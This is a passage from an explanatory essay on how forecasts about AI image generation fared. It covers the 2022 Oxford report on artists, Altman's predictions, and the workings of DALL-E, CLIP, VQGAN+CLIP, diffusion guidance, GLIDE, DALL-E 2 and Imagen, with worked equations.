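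The report makes several claims that the headline runs together, and the events of 2022 affected them differently.

Ploin and her co-authors found that artists thought themselves irreplaceable in giving images the context and intention that turn them into artworks. DALL-E 2 did little to challenge this claim, since a person still had to want a picture and decide what it was for. The claim is nearly true by definition, because if an artwork has to express a human intention, no machine can make one alone, however good its pictures are. But the definition does not require the person with the intention to be an artist, and after 2022 it could be anyone able to describe a picture in a sentence.

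They also reported that creative choices were beyond current technology. Ploin's examples in the announcement were what material to use, what to draw and what message to convey. The new systems filled in details that an illustrator would otherwise have had to decide, though one can argue about whether a program "chooses" anything. A user who asked for a sloth with a glowing treasure chest chose the subject and any message, but the program determined the pose, the lighting, the background and most of the colours.

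Ploin and colleagues made their boldest claim about who would succeed, writing that the future of machine-learning art clearly belonged to people "with both technical and artistic skills". This prediction held up poorly, because DALL-E 2 required neither programming nor drawing. On launch day, Altman called it an example of a world where people are limited only by their ideas and no longer by their skills. The claim may still hold for the small field the researchers had in mind, where artists build or modify their own systems for galleries. They noted in a footnote that people without training were making pictures on websites such as GANBreeder, and that others were debating whether this would "democratise" art, but they treated this as a separate community and did not study it.

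The announcement contains hedges that its headline omits. Ploin said that "current" AI could not replicate creative decisions, and that "for now" nobody could turn life experience into data. Neither statement was a prediction about April. She was less careful in saying that human agency in the creative process "is never going away", but that claim is about people staying involved, as DALL-E 2 users did.

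The choice of interviewees is a more serious limit. Ploin and colleagues interviewed fine and media artists, but not commercial illustrators as a group. One of the artists, Jake Elwes, described work that merely imitates painting as "so uninteresting" and derivative, unless it provoked a discussion. That is a reasonable view for someone whose work depends on ideas. But when an illustrator paints foxes for publishers, the publisher may supply the idea and pay mainly for a good picture in a familiar style. If the researchers had asked 14 such illustrators what they would do when a machine could paint the fox, they might have written a different report.

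### Who expected a different order?

Doubts about the expected order of automation are much older than 2022. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over millions of years, so they feel effortless to people although they are extremely complicated. Moravec's observation suggested that some office work would be automated before plumbing. Its implication for pictures was less clear, because drawing depends on perception as well as thought.

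By 2021, Altman had changed his mind about part of the order. Karpf quotes his essay from that year, *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which he predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work within a decade. This forecast put professional work ahead of factory work and did not mention artists.

On 13 June 2021 he made the comparison more directly on Twitter. According to SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024), which includes a screenshot, he predicted that AI would cut the cost of work done on computers faster than the cost of physical labour, contrary to what most people expected. He posted this almost ten months before DALL-E 2, so it was a real prediction, but he was not an ordinary observer, since he ran OpenAI, which had shown the first DALL-E that January. His prediction also covered all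 computer work, from an accountant's spreadsheet to an illustrator's digital painting, and he did not specify which would come first.

These statements make his launch-day post look less like a sudden change of mind. By April 2022 he had believed for at least ten months that computer work would be automated before physical labour. After DALL-E 2, he added a view about where creative work came in that order.

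### Did the order reverse?

On launch day, Altman wrote that AI now seemed to be automating work "in the opposite order" to the one people had expected, with creative work first and physical labour last.

The claim about the past is roughly right. Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, written at about the time he had in mind, put drivers and factory workers in the first wave of automation and artists in the second. But it also put office clerks in the first wave and counted delicate manual work as a bottleneck to automation, so it implied that some desk work would be automated before some physical labour.

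As for what was happening, the evidence is good that much physical work was coming later than creative work. McKinsey calculated in 2023 how far generative AI had raised the share of each occupation's work that machines could in theory do:

| Occupations | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Education and workforce training | 39 |
| Business and legal professionals | 30 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 29 |
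| Creatives and arts management | 25 |
| Office support | 21 |
| Production work | 9 |
| Transport services | 7 |
| Builders | 4 |

These are increases, and some physical jobs started from a high level because machines had been taking over factory work for decades. Over that longer period, physical labour did go first. The reversal Altman described applies only to the abilities AI was gaining around 2022.

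The evidence that creative work was automated before cognitive work is much weaker. Teachers, lawyers and engineers all saw bigger increases than artists, and McKinsey's revised dates for creativity and logical reasoning are the same. Altman argued that DALL-E 2 could produce a "complete work", whereas Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was still very far from writing a full program. This was a fair comparison in April 2022, but a picture is a much smaller job than a program. Copilot could already finish short pieces of code, and DALL-E 2 could not illustrate a whole book with the same character on every page. Machines became able to produce small finished pieces of both kinds of work at about the same time.

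Altman still expected physical work to be automated last. Futurism's *Big Spenders* reported that, at a public question-and-answer session in early 2026, he described progress in work "you can do in front of a computer" as certain and said robotics looked likely to follow soon. By then he was less sure that AI's ability to do a task would quickly eliminate the jobs that involved it. In TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, he said he no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talked about.

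## Early signs in 2021

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, which made pictures from captions, and CLIP, which scored how well a caption fitted a picture. It kept DALL-E to itself but let anyone download CLIP, which made free text-to-image programs possible. By March 2022, when Oxford announced that machines could not replace artists, anyone with a web browser could type a sentence into one of these programs and get a picture. In the fifteen months after OpenAI's announcement, an outsider who read the papers and tried the free tools could have learned a good deal about what was coming.

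### DALL-E

DALL-E handled a picture as if it were text. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, describe how they did the same with pictures:

1. A first network learned to compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. Each token was one of 8,192 possible codes and stood for a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels.
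2. The team put the caption's tokens, up to 256 of them, in front of the picture's 1,024 to make one long sequence.
3. A second network, with 12 billion adjustable numbers, learned to predict each token from the ones before it. It trained on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet.
4. To make a new picture, the program started with only the caption. It predicted the first picture token, then the second, and so on up to the 1,024th. The first network then turned the grid back into pixels.

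If *c* is the caption and *t*₁ to *t*₁₀₂₄ are the picture tokens, the probability of a particular picture is

P(picture | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(t₁₀₂₄ | c, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃)

Suppose the prompt is "a corgi on a beach" and the program has filled the top rows with blue sky. It might give a 60% chance to a code for more sky, 10% to a code for the tip of an ear, and the rest to thousands of other codes. It picks one at random according to those chances, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. It never goes back to change a code, so if the ear lands in an awkward place, the rest of the dog has to fit around it.

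Because the results varied so much, OpenAI had DALL-E produce 512 pictures for each prompt, scored them with CLIP, and published a selection. OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), showed the top 32. When Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with older systems in their paper, they showed only the best of the 512.

Because CLIP selected the 32 displayed pictures from 512 per prompt, they are limited evidence of how often DALL-E succeeded. If one picture in 16 was good, DALL-E would make 32 good ones per prompt on average, enough for a perfect judge to fill the display. If only one in a hundred was good, the chance of at least one good picture among 512 would still be 1 − 0.99<sup>512</sup>, or about 99.4%. CLIP was not a perfect judge, so a display of mostly good pictures implies a success rate higher than one in 16, but how much higher can't be determined from the display.

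Selecting pictures this way was also slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026) mentions 30 seconds as a possible time for making one picture with this kind of model on a graphics processor. At that speed, making 512 pictures one after another would take more than four hours.

OpenAI disclosed the selection. A copy of its announcement, *DALL·E*, archived in November 2021 gives the same numbers, so anyone who read it before DALL-E 2 came out could have taken the selection into account. The company also described DALL-E's failures. The more objects a prompt named, the more often DALL-E mixed up their colours, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could leave no correct pictures. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, they sometimes got both animals in sweaters, or a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

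### CLIP

Programmers had usually trained image-recognition networks on pictures that people had labelled for the purpose, which was expensive. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, more than 25,000 workers labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead used 400 million pictures that already had text next to them on the internet. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 picture-text pairs for each, so that common subjects would not crowd out the rest.

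CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real lists are long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a photograph of a corgi becomes (0.6, 0.8), the caption "a corgi on a beach" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and "a bowl of soup" becomes (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the corgi caption scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the soup caption scores 0.

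In training, CLIP received 32,768 pictures and their captions at a time, which makes more than a billion possible pairings. Each round adjusted both networks to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the scores of the others. Radford's team had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was much less efficient, probably because people can describe one picture in many ways.

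CLIP could score how well a picture matched the phrase "a serene landscape" without anyone having defined serenity. It did not measure artistic value, but it gave an outsider in 2021 a reason to doubt Frey and Osborne's argument that programmers would first have to spell out human values.

Still, OpenAI found that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture. If a prompt asked for three dogs, CLIP might well give a high score to a picture with four.

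### What people said in January 2021

The first reactions to DALL-E resembled those to DALL-E 2 a year later. Willison (2021), in *5th January 2021*, called the examples "astonishing" on the day of the announcement. One example was a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, and he wrote that the program "generates exactly that". Five days later, The Next Web's *Here’s how OpenAI’s magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) described a jaw-dropping effect, but added that some machine-learning paper or demo had this effect "every few months". Such frequent surprises gave reason to expect another within the year, even without knowing what would cause it.

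Some of the surprise people associate with 2022 was already present in January 2021, including among the people who built DALL-E. Aditya Ramesh, who led the work, told CNN Business (*A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*) that he was surprised by how well DALL-E could blend two unrelated ideas into something that looked usable, such as a chair shaped like an avocado. OpenAI also hadn't expected DALL-E to be able to redraw a photograph of a cat as a sketch, which nobody had designed it to do.

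Mark Riedl, who studied AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told CNN Business that the pictures looked "really coherent". He could not use DALL-E directly, because OpenAI's web page only let visitors change parts of a prompt by choosing from lists of words. He chose a combination that was probably rare in the training data, a shrimp in pyjamas flying a kite. The results were fuzzier and more blob-like than those of the radish. Riedl suggested that the program did better with ideas that were common on the internet, and said he was really surprised by how many pictures of cartoon vegetables there must be online.

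Riedl had raised a related doubt on Twitter, that DALL-E might have been copying more than it appeared to. He found that searching Google for phrases such as "cartoon daikon" turned up similar pictures, as Wakefield reported for the BBC in *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu*. Riedl also pointed to the system's failed attempts to cross a snail with a harmonica, though he admitted that he wasn't sure how he would do it himself. Even so, he later told the BBC that the system impressed him.

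CNN Business sent OpenAI four prompts of its own. The pictures of pandas eating candyfloss came out well. Many of the pictures of a flamingo playing tennis with a cat looked strange, and only one of the boats had "happy birthday" clearly written on it. The test was small but fairer than the published examples, because OpenAI had not chosen the prompts.

Neither CNN Business nor the BBC quoted anyone who gave a date for better results, though CNN Business suggested future uses such as photo editing and furniture design. The BBC's Wakefield mistakenly wrote that DALL-E had trained on 12 billion pictures. It had trained on 250 million, and the model had 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Anyone making a forecast from the BBC article would therefore have underestimated how much room there was to add data, by a wide margin.

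In February, literary scholar Ted Underwood's *why sf hasnt prepared us to imagine machine learning* (2021) treated DALL-E and CLIP as part of a plot twist that had begun with language models. Underwood thought people had not known "what genre we're even in" until then, but could now guess where the 2020s were heading.

### Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP

OpenAI had built CLIP to recognise pictures, and its announcement did not clearly suggest that CLIP could help make them. Within a day, hobbyists had found that it could, according to *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's 2021 history of the art that followed. These hobbyists included Mario Klingemann, whose work showing an endless series of portraits had been sold by Sotheby's in 2019, and Ryan Murdock, a 23-year-old cognitive neuroscience student at the University of Utah.

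Murdock told Digital Trends that his program, Big Sleep, combined CLIP with BigGAN, a Google GAN that turned random numbers into pictures. BigGAN could not take a written prompt, but if CLIP could score its pictures against a sentence, a program could keep changing BigGAN's input numbers to raise the score. Another programmer had begun turning this into a simple tool by 18 January, the creation date given in Ecosyste.ms' *big-sleep*. According to the instructions on GitHub, anyone with a suitable graphics card could install it and type `dream "a pyramid made of ice"`.

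In the spring, Murdock and the artist and programmer Katherine Crowson replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator by researchers at Heidelberg. One of them was Patrick Esser, who would later help lead the work on Stable Diffusion. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)* credits Murdock with the idea of combining VQGAN and CLIP. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the method, which had been public since April 2021:

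1. The program starts with random noise, stored as a list of numbers, *z*, that VQGAN can turn into a picture.
2. VQGAN makes the picture.
3. The program makes many altered copies of it, for instance by cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
4. CLIP compares each copy with the prompt, and the program averages the results into one measure of mismatch.
5. The program calculates how a small change to each number in *z* would affect the mismatch, and changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces it.
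6. It returns to step 2. Crowson and colleagues repeated the loop 400 times for each picture.

The altered copies are there because a single view gives an erratic score. The team also added a penalty for large values in *z*, so that the program minimised

loss = mismatch + α × (average of z²)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, patches of unwanted texture often appeared. With it, a number in *z* stays close to zero unless making it larger improves the match enough to be worth the cost.

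The procedure resembles DeepDream's, and Murdock named Big Sleep partly after it. Unlike DeepDream users, who could only aim for labels on the network's list, Big Sleep users could type anything. CLIP also did more in these programs than in DALL-E, with its scores guiding the drawing from the start instead of only ranking finished pictures.

#### What the pictures looked like

The pictures matched their prompts loosely. ML Berkeley described them as "weird, trippy, and abstract", and as less precise than DALL-E's. A prompt for a city at night produced an abstract arrangement of lights. Big Sleep's pictures tended to look painted, and VQGAN's looked more like sculpture.

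The method probably explains much of this. The loop changed the image to raise CLIP's score for the prompt, and CLIP is poor at counting. If a second tower raised the score for "a castle", the program would add one, and then perhaps part of a third, without checking whether the building could stand up.

Fans of this art often liked it for its strangeness, which made it easy to underestimate as a sign of what was coming. An illustrator who saw these pictures in May 2021 would have seen an unusual new style, but not much that a publisher would accept in place of a painting of a fox.

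Crowson's team asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, using 12 prompts and a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6. A small imitation of DALL-E called minDALL-E averaged 2.7, and the better of two versions of GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion model of December 2021, averaged 3.3. The other systems had an advantage, because the team picked the best of five pictures from each of them but used VQGAN+CLIP's first attempt.

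These results don't show that hobbyists had overtaken OpenAI, because Crowson's team chose the prompts, told the raters to value a good match to the prompt above a good-looking picture, and had to use reduced versions of the competing systems. The GLIDE that OpenAI released had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with a reported 5 billion in the full model, and minDALL-E was about a ninth the size of DALL-E. OpenAI's researchers had refused the team access to the full models, and the team complained in a footnote that there was no verifiable evidence for these models "other than the word of OpenAI employees".

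In 2021, outsiders had difficulty judging the state of the art. The systems they could try were behind the best ones, so relying only on their own tests would have led them to underestimate the technology. They would have overestimated it if they took the published pictures as typical, because the company that owned the best systems had selected those pictures.

### Notebooks, prompt tricks and WOMBO Dream

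Murdock and Crowson shared their programs as notebooks, web pages that contain code and run it on Google's computers for free, so most users never installed anything. Users opened the page, typed a prompt, started the code and waited. They didn't need to know how to program, so Ploin and colleagues' view that the future belonged to people with both technical and artistic skills was already out of date for this kind of picture.

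Users soon found that a prompt's wording could matter as much as the choice of generator. In the online chat of EleutherAI, the research group that later supported Stable Diffusion, someone discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine" made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP had probably learned from many polished game images with those words in their captions, so it gave similarly polished pictures a higher score. "Trending on artstation" worked the same way, because ArtStation is a website where professional artists show their work. With both phrases in the prompt, a hut in a blizzard looked more like an edited photograph or a game scene than like the dreamlike pictures of a few months earlier.

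Users took several months to find the Unreal Engine trick, although neither network changed in that time. The programs could therefore do more than their early pictures suggested. An outsider who tried VQGAN+CLIP once in April would have had the wrong impression of it by the summer, even if no laboratory had published anything new.

WOMBO Dream made the process even simpler by removing the notebook, so people could type a phrase online and get a picture. It was probably the first of these tools to reach a mass audience, and it produced the blurred landscape behind the cover of *AI and the Arts*. By then its users included people with no interest in how it worked, a group the notebooks had never quite reached.

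These events were mixed evidence about whether the public would get to use the best systems. In January 2021 OpenAI had not decided how or when to release DALL-E, which supported the view of someone like Carla, who gave only a 10% chance of public access if the technology existed. But hobbyists had found a rough substitute within a day and were giving it away within weeks. They could do so only because OpenAI had released CLIP, so Carla's 10% was not absurd. It was probably too low, though, because the public got something similar even though OpenAI had not released DALL-E.

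### Forecasts before DALL-E 2

People had noticed the trend years earlier. In May 2017, a post on the art blog Gurney Journey titled *text to image synthesis* gave the example of a request for a realistic picture of a small bird with a pink breast and crown. According to the post, human picture-makers could still pride themselves on being able to paint one from a description alone, but computers were "starting to get good at it".

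That was right about the direction, but birds were a special case. Researchers had a standard collection of captioned bird photographs, and a network trained only on those could draw birds quite well. In 2021 the best of these networks still beat DALL-E at birds by a wide margin. DALL-E's advantage was that it could also draw a chair shaped like an avocado, which progress on birds had given little reason to expect.

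In a 2019 entry in *Research Ideas*, the writer and independent researcher Gwern made the bolder claim that GANs were unstable because they were too small, and that they would work well with billions of parameters and billions of images. Most researchers thought GANs were too unstable to work at a very large scale. Later GANs largely confirmed Gwern's view about the value of scale, but the best-known systems of 2022 used diffusion instead of GANs.

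The dates on Gwern's page also need care. An entry dated 5 May 2020 mentions how surprisingly well CLIP-based methods can generate images, but OpenAI didn't release CLIP until eight months later, so Gwern must have revised the entry after that. The 2019 entry also mentions later work. He may well have made the claim in 2019, but its present wording is weaker evidence of that than an unaltered page would be.

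By September 2020, computers could generate pictures of more than birds, but not well. *Models are learning how to generate images from captions* (2020) compared one team's results to a child's stick figure, with the right concepts but little else. It suggested that the work might eventually help robots understand their surroundings and, sooner, help researchers see what their models had learned. DALL-E's avocado chairs appeared about four months later. The short interval was a good reason to expect more fast progress, but two results were weak evidence of a trend, especially since the DALL-E images had been selected from 512 candidates.

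Earlier researchers had mostly designed cleverer networks and trained them on small collections of pictures. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether the small collections and small models were the real limit, and concluded that scale "may be a useful driver for progress on this task". Radford and colleagues had found something similar with CLIP, whose ability to recognise new kinds of pictures improved smoothly and predictably with computing power. Together, these two public papers gave good reason to expect better pictures soon, but they did not indicate that DALL-E 2 would also replace token-by-token prediction with diffusion.

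ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams* came closest to describing what using the new systems would be like. It praised the prompt tricks, expressed hope that prompting would become easier "as models get even larger and more powerful", and ended with a section headed "This is Just The Beginning". It gave no date, so readers in the summer of 2021 could not tell from it whether convincing pictures were months or years away.

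## How the 2022 systems worked

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models. They differ mainly in how they turn the prompt into numbers and how they limit the computation needed to make a large picture. Researchers had published most of the shared method by December 2021, so a specialist who read the right papers could have known roughly how DALL-E 2 would work more than three months before OpenAI announced it.

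### Adding noise and removing it

The idea came from physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed gradually destroying the structure in data, much as a drop of ink spreads through water, and training a program to reverse the process. Reversing it all at once would be very hard. But if each step adds only a little noise that follows a bell curve, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, and the program only has to estimate that curve's centre and width. The team tested the method on data including handwritten digits, tree bark and tiny photographs.

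Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that they knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could make high-quality pictures, and then provided one. Their training procedure goes like this:

1. Take a real picture, *x*₀, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Pick a step, *t*, at random from 1 to 1,000. Higher steps mean more noise.
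3. Mix the picture with random noise, *ε*, in the proportions for that step.
4. Have the network predict the noise from the mixture, and adjust the network to make the error smaller.

The mixture is

x<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> x₀ + b<sub>t</sub> ε

where a<sub>t</sub> is the picture's share, b<sub>t</sub> is the noise's share, and their squares add up to 1. With the settings in the 2020 paper, the picture's share falls to about 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, when nothing recognisable is left. Training minimises

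loss = average of ‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t)‖²

where ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's prediction and the double bars mean that the squared errors for all the pixels are added together.

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise for it is −1. At step 500 the mixture is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × (−1) = −0.82. The network receives this number, along with those for all the other pixels, and must predict the noise, −1. If it predicts −0.9, the squared error is only 0.01, but recovering the original pixel from that prediction gives (−0.82 + 0.96 × 0.9) / 0.28 ≈ 0.16 instead of 0.5. At high noise levels, a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the picture, which is one reason to remove the noise gradually.

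To make a new picture, the program starts at step 1,000 with pure noise and repeats this calculation down to step 1:

x<sub>t−1</sub> = (x<sub>t</sub> − (β<sub>t</sub> / b<sub>t</sub>) × ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t)) / √(1 − β<sub>t</sub>) + σ<sub>t</sub> z

Here β<sub>t</sub> is a small number that rises from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000. At step 500, the program subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise. It then adds a little fresh noise, *z*, at a strength of σ<sub>t</sub>, except at the final step. Unlike the first DALL-E, the program works on the whole picture at every step, so it can still move a badly placed ear while there is plenty of noise left.

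Ho and colleagues first derived a loss from probability theory that gave each noise level a different weight. Dropping the weights produced the simpler loss above and much better pictures, probably because training then put more emphasis on very noisy pictures, where the task is hardest. On a standard collection of tiny photographs, the FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, fell from 13.5 to 3.2 (lower is better).

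GANs were still faster than diffusion models because they make a picture in a single pass. But they are difficult to train, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that GANs' good results were mostly confined to image collections with little variety. A program that has to draw whatever a user types must learn from a wide variety of pictures, which diffusion models handled much better.

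### Making the picture follow the prompt

As described so far, the network would produce a random picture. To make it respond to a prompt, programmers also give it each picture's caption during training, so that it learns to predict the noise from both the mixture and the caption.

The words reach the picture through a calculation called attention. For each area of the picture, the network works out how relevant each word is and takes in a weighted mix of the words' numbers. If the caption is "a corgi on a beach", an area near the bottom might give 70% of its weight to "beach" and 10% to "corgi". In the usual notation,

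attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q comes from the areas of the picture, K and V come from the words, and *d* is the length of the lists being compared. Softmax turns the relevance scores into percentages that add up to 100.

A network trained this way still tends to follow captions loosely, which guidance corrects. In an early version, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI used a separate recognition network to push each step towards a chosen label, such as "malamute". Ho and Salimans (2022) objected in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that this required training an extra network on noisy pictures and resembled an attack designed to fool a recognition network. Some popular measures of picture quality also rely on recognition networks, so the method might improve the scores more than the pictures.

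Their alternative, which they had presented in a shorter paper in 2021, needs only the diffusion model itself. During training, programmers remove the caption from some of the examples, so the network also learns to work without one. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, removed 20% of captions in a final round of training. When the program makes a picture, it predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt, *c*, and once with an empty prompt, ∅. It then combines the two predictions:

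ε̂ = ε(∅) + s × (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The number *s* is the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with *w* = *s* − 1, so their *w* = 0 corresponds to *s* = 1 in the usual notation.) At *s* = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the program goes further in the direction that the prompt moved the prediction.

For example, a pixel where the corgi's fur might go could have a red value of 0.6 at a step where the picture's share is 0.8 and the noise's share is 0.6. The network might predict noise of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.4 with it. Each weight gives a combined prediction, ε̂, which implies a finished red value of (0.6 − 0.6 × ε̂) / 0.8.

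| Guidance weight | Combined noise prediction | Implied red in the finished pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the prompt) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 1.13 |

The prompt alone makes the pixel only slightly redder. A weight of 3 makes it redder than in either prediction, and has much the same effect on every other feature that the prompt makes more likely. The resulting picture looks more like a corgi on a beach than a typical photograph with that caption does.

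At a weight of 10, the pixel has gone past 1, the highest value allowed. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Imagen, found that such values were why strong guidance produced garish, unnatural pictures. Cutting every value off at 1 helped but lost detail. For example, three neighbouring pixels at 0.9, 1.13 and 1.25 would become 0.9, 1 and 1, making two of them identical. Imagen instead finds a high value that nearly all the pixels stay below, cuts off anything beyond it, and divides everything by it. If that value is 1.25, the three pixels become 0.72, 0.90 and 1, so all three remain distinct. This let the team use much stronger guidance than earlier systems.

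Guidance also reduces variety. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DALL-E 2, shows pictures GLIDE generated of a green vase of red roses at increasing guidance weights. As the weight increased, the pictures became more alike in camera angle, colour and vase size. This may not matter much to a user who wants one good picture, and it could even help, since fewer attempts will be odd.

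Hobbyists had been steering pictures with CLIP since January 2021, and Nichol and colleagues compared that approach with the new one. CLIP gave higher scores to the pictures it had steered, but human raters preferred the others for both realism and fit to the caption. The team suspected that the steering exploited quirks in CLIP's scoring, which is probably also why VQGAN+CLIP added extra towers to a castle. *Generative Models* (2026) explains the difference by noting that a recognition network can ignore most of a picture as long as it gets the label right, whereas a diffusion model has to account for all of it. Someone who judged the field in 2021 by its CLIP-steered pictures was therefore judging a method that the best laboratory systems were about to drop.

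### From 64 pixels to 1,024

DALL-E 2 and Imagen first make a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. One extra diffusion model then enlarges it to 256 by 256, and another enlarges that to 1,024 by 1,024. This avoids most of the work of making the picture at full size from the start, because a diffusion model has to process every pixel at every step, and the full-size picture has 256 times as many pixels as the small one.

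Each of these models starts from noise at the larger size and receives the smaller picture as a guide. It has to invent plausible fur and sand, but the smaller picture already settles where the dog stands. This is an easier job, so DALL-E 2 uses smaller networks and fewer steps for it:

| Stage of DALL-E 2 | Adjustable numbers in the network | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Making the 64 × 64 picture | 3.5 billion | 250 |
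| Enlarging it to 256 × 256 | 700 million | 27 |
| Enlarging it to 1,024 × 1,024 | 300 million | 15 |

Enlarging models trained only on clean, shrunken photographs would not have learned to cope with the flaws in a generated picture, so both teams slightly damaged the small pictures during training. OpenAI blurred them in one stage and used a wider mix of damage in the other. Google added noise and gave the network the noise level as an input. Imagen's enlarging models also use the prompt, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the prompt made no difference in DALL-E 2's and left it out.

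DALL-E 2's pictures of Times Square lacked fine detail, and its designers suspected that this was because the system starts with a 64 by 64 pixel picture, which has little room for it. A billboard might be only three or four pixels wide at that stage, so the enlarging models have to fill in the missing detail.

### GLIDE

OpenAI described GLIDE in December 2021. It was the company's first system to combine captions, diffusion and this kind of guidance. One model with 3.5 billion parameters generated a 64-by-64-pixel image, and another with 1.5 billion enlarged it to 256 by 256.

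Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE on the same 250 million captioned pictures as the first DALL-E, with roughly the same amount of computing. Its main model was less than a third of DALL-E's size, and it did not need CLIP to pick the best of hundreds of attempts, yet raters clearly preferred its pictures. Since the data and computing had hardly changed, the improvement must have come mostly from the method. In early 2021, Ramesh and his co-authors had given good reasons to expect progress from scale, but a forecast that made better pictures depend on bigger budgets would have been too pessimistic.

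GLIDE could also edit pictures. A user could erase part of a picture and describe what should go there, and the program would fill the gap in a matching style. In one example, the team generated "a cozy living room" and then added a painting of a corgi above the couch, then a coffee table, then a vase of flowers, each with its own prompt.

The paper also describes a tool that could let people make varied pictures with "unprecedented ease", and warns that releasing the model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to produce convincing disinformation. So in December 2021, people at OpenAI already took seriously the possibility that unskilled people would find such a tool easy to use, although they didn't say when. The version they released was unlikely to persuade many others of this, because it had 300 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the main model, and the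 team had removed pictures of people from its training data.

### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 added an intermediate stage between the caption and the picture. CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, called an embedding, records roughly what the picture shows and in what style. Ramesh and colleagues trained a diffusion model to do the reverse and make a picture from an embedding. To get from a caption to a picture, DALL-E 2 does the following:

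1. CLIP turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A model called the prior, with a billion adjustable numbers, uses the caption and its embedding to generate two possible picture embeddings. It keeps the one that matches the caption better.
3. A second model, the decoder, turns that embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. It has the same design as GLIDE's main model.
4. The enlarging models bring the picture up to full size.

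If *y* is the caption, *z* the picture embedding and *x* the picture, the probability of a particular picture is

P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor, and the decoder supplies the second. "A corgi on a beach" could describe a photograph at sunset or a watercolour of a puppy. The prior selects one of these possibilities before the decoder generates the image.

A decoder could also learn to work directly from the caption's embedding, without a prior. To test whether the prior was worth adding, the team built small versions of both designs. Raters preferred the one with a prior 57% of the time for realism and 53% for matching the caption, with a margin of error of about three points. So the prior probably made the pictures somewhat more realistic, but the difference in caption matching could be due to chance.

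The clearer benefit was variety. In DALL-E 2, the embedding fixed the main content before the decoder applied guidance, so stronger guidance improved the lighting and shadows without making all the vases look alike. Users could also start from a picture instead of a caption. CLIP turned a painting into an embedding, and the decoder made new pictures with the same subject and style but different details. Roughly speaking, averaging the embeddings of two pictures blended them. However, embeddings recorded which colours and objects were present better than which colour belonged to which object.

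In OpenAI's own tests, DALL-E 2's pictures were about as realistic as GLIDE's and more varied, but matched their captions slightly less well. OpenAI had therefore reached much the same level of realism with GLIDE four months before the DALL-E 2 announcement astonished people. However, the tests used the research version of DALL-E 2. OpenAI trained the version released to users for longer, on a larger set of pictures filtered for safety and visual appeal.

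### Imagen

Google's team left the prior out of Imagen and concentrated on interpreting the prompt. Earlier systems had mostly learned language from captions, which are short and repetitive. Imagen uses T5-XXL, a Google language model trained on about 800 gigabytes of text and no images. The part of T5-XXL that Imagen uses has 4.6 billion parameters. The model that generates the first small picture has 2 billion, and the two that enlarge it have 1 billion between them, so about 60% of the system's parameters are used to interpret the prompt.

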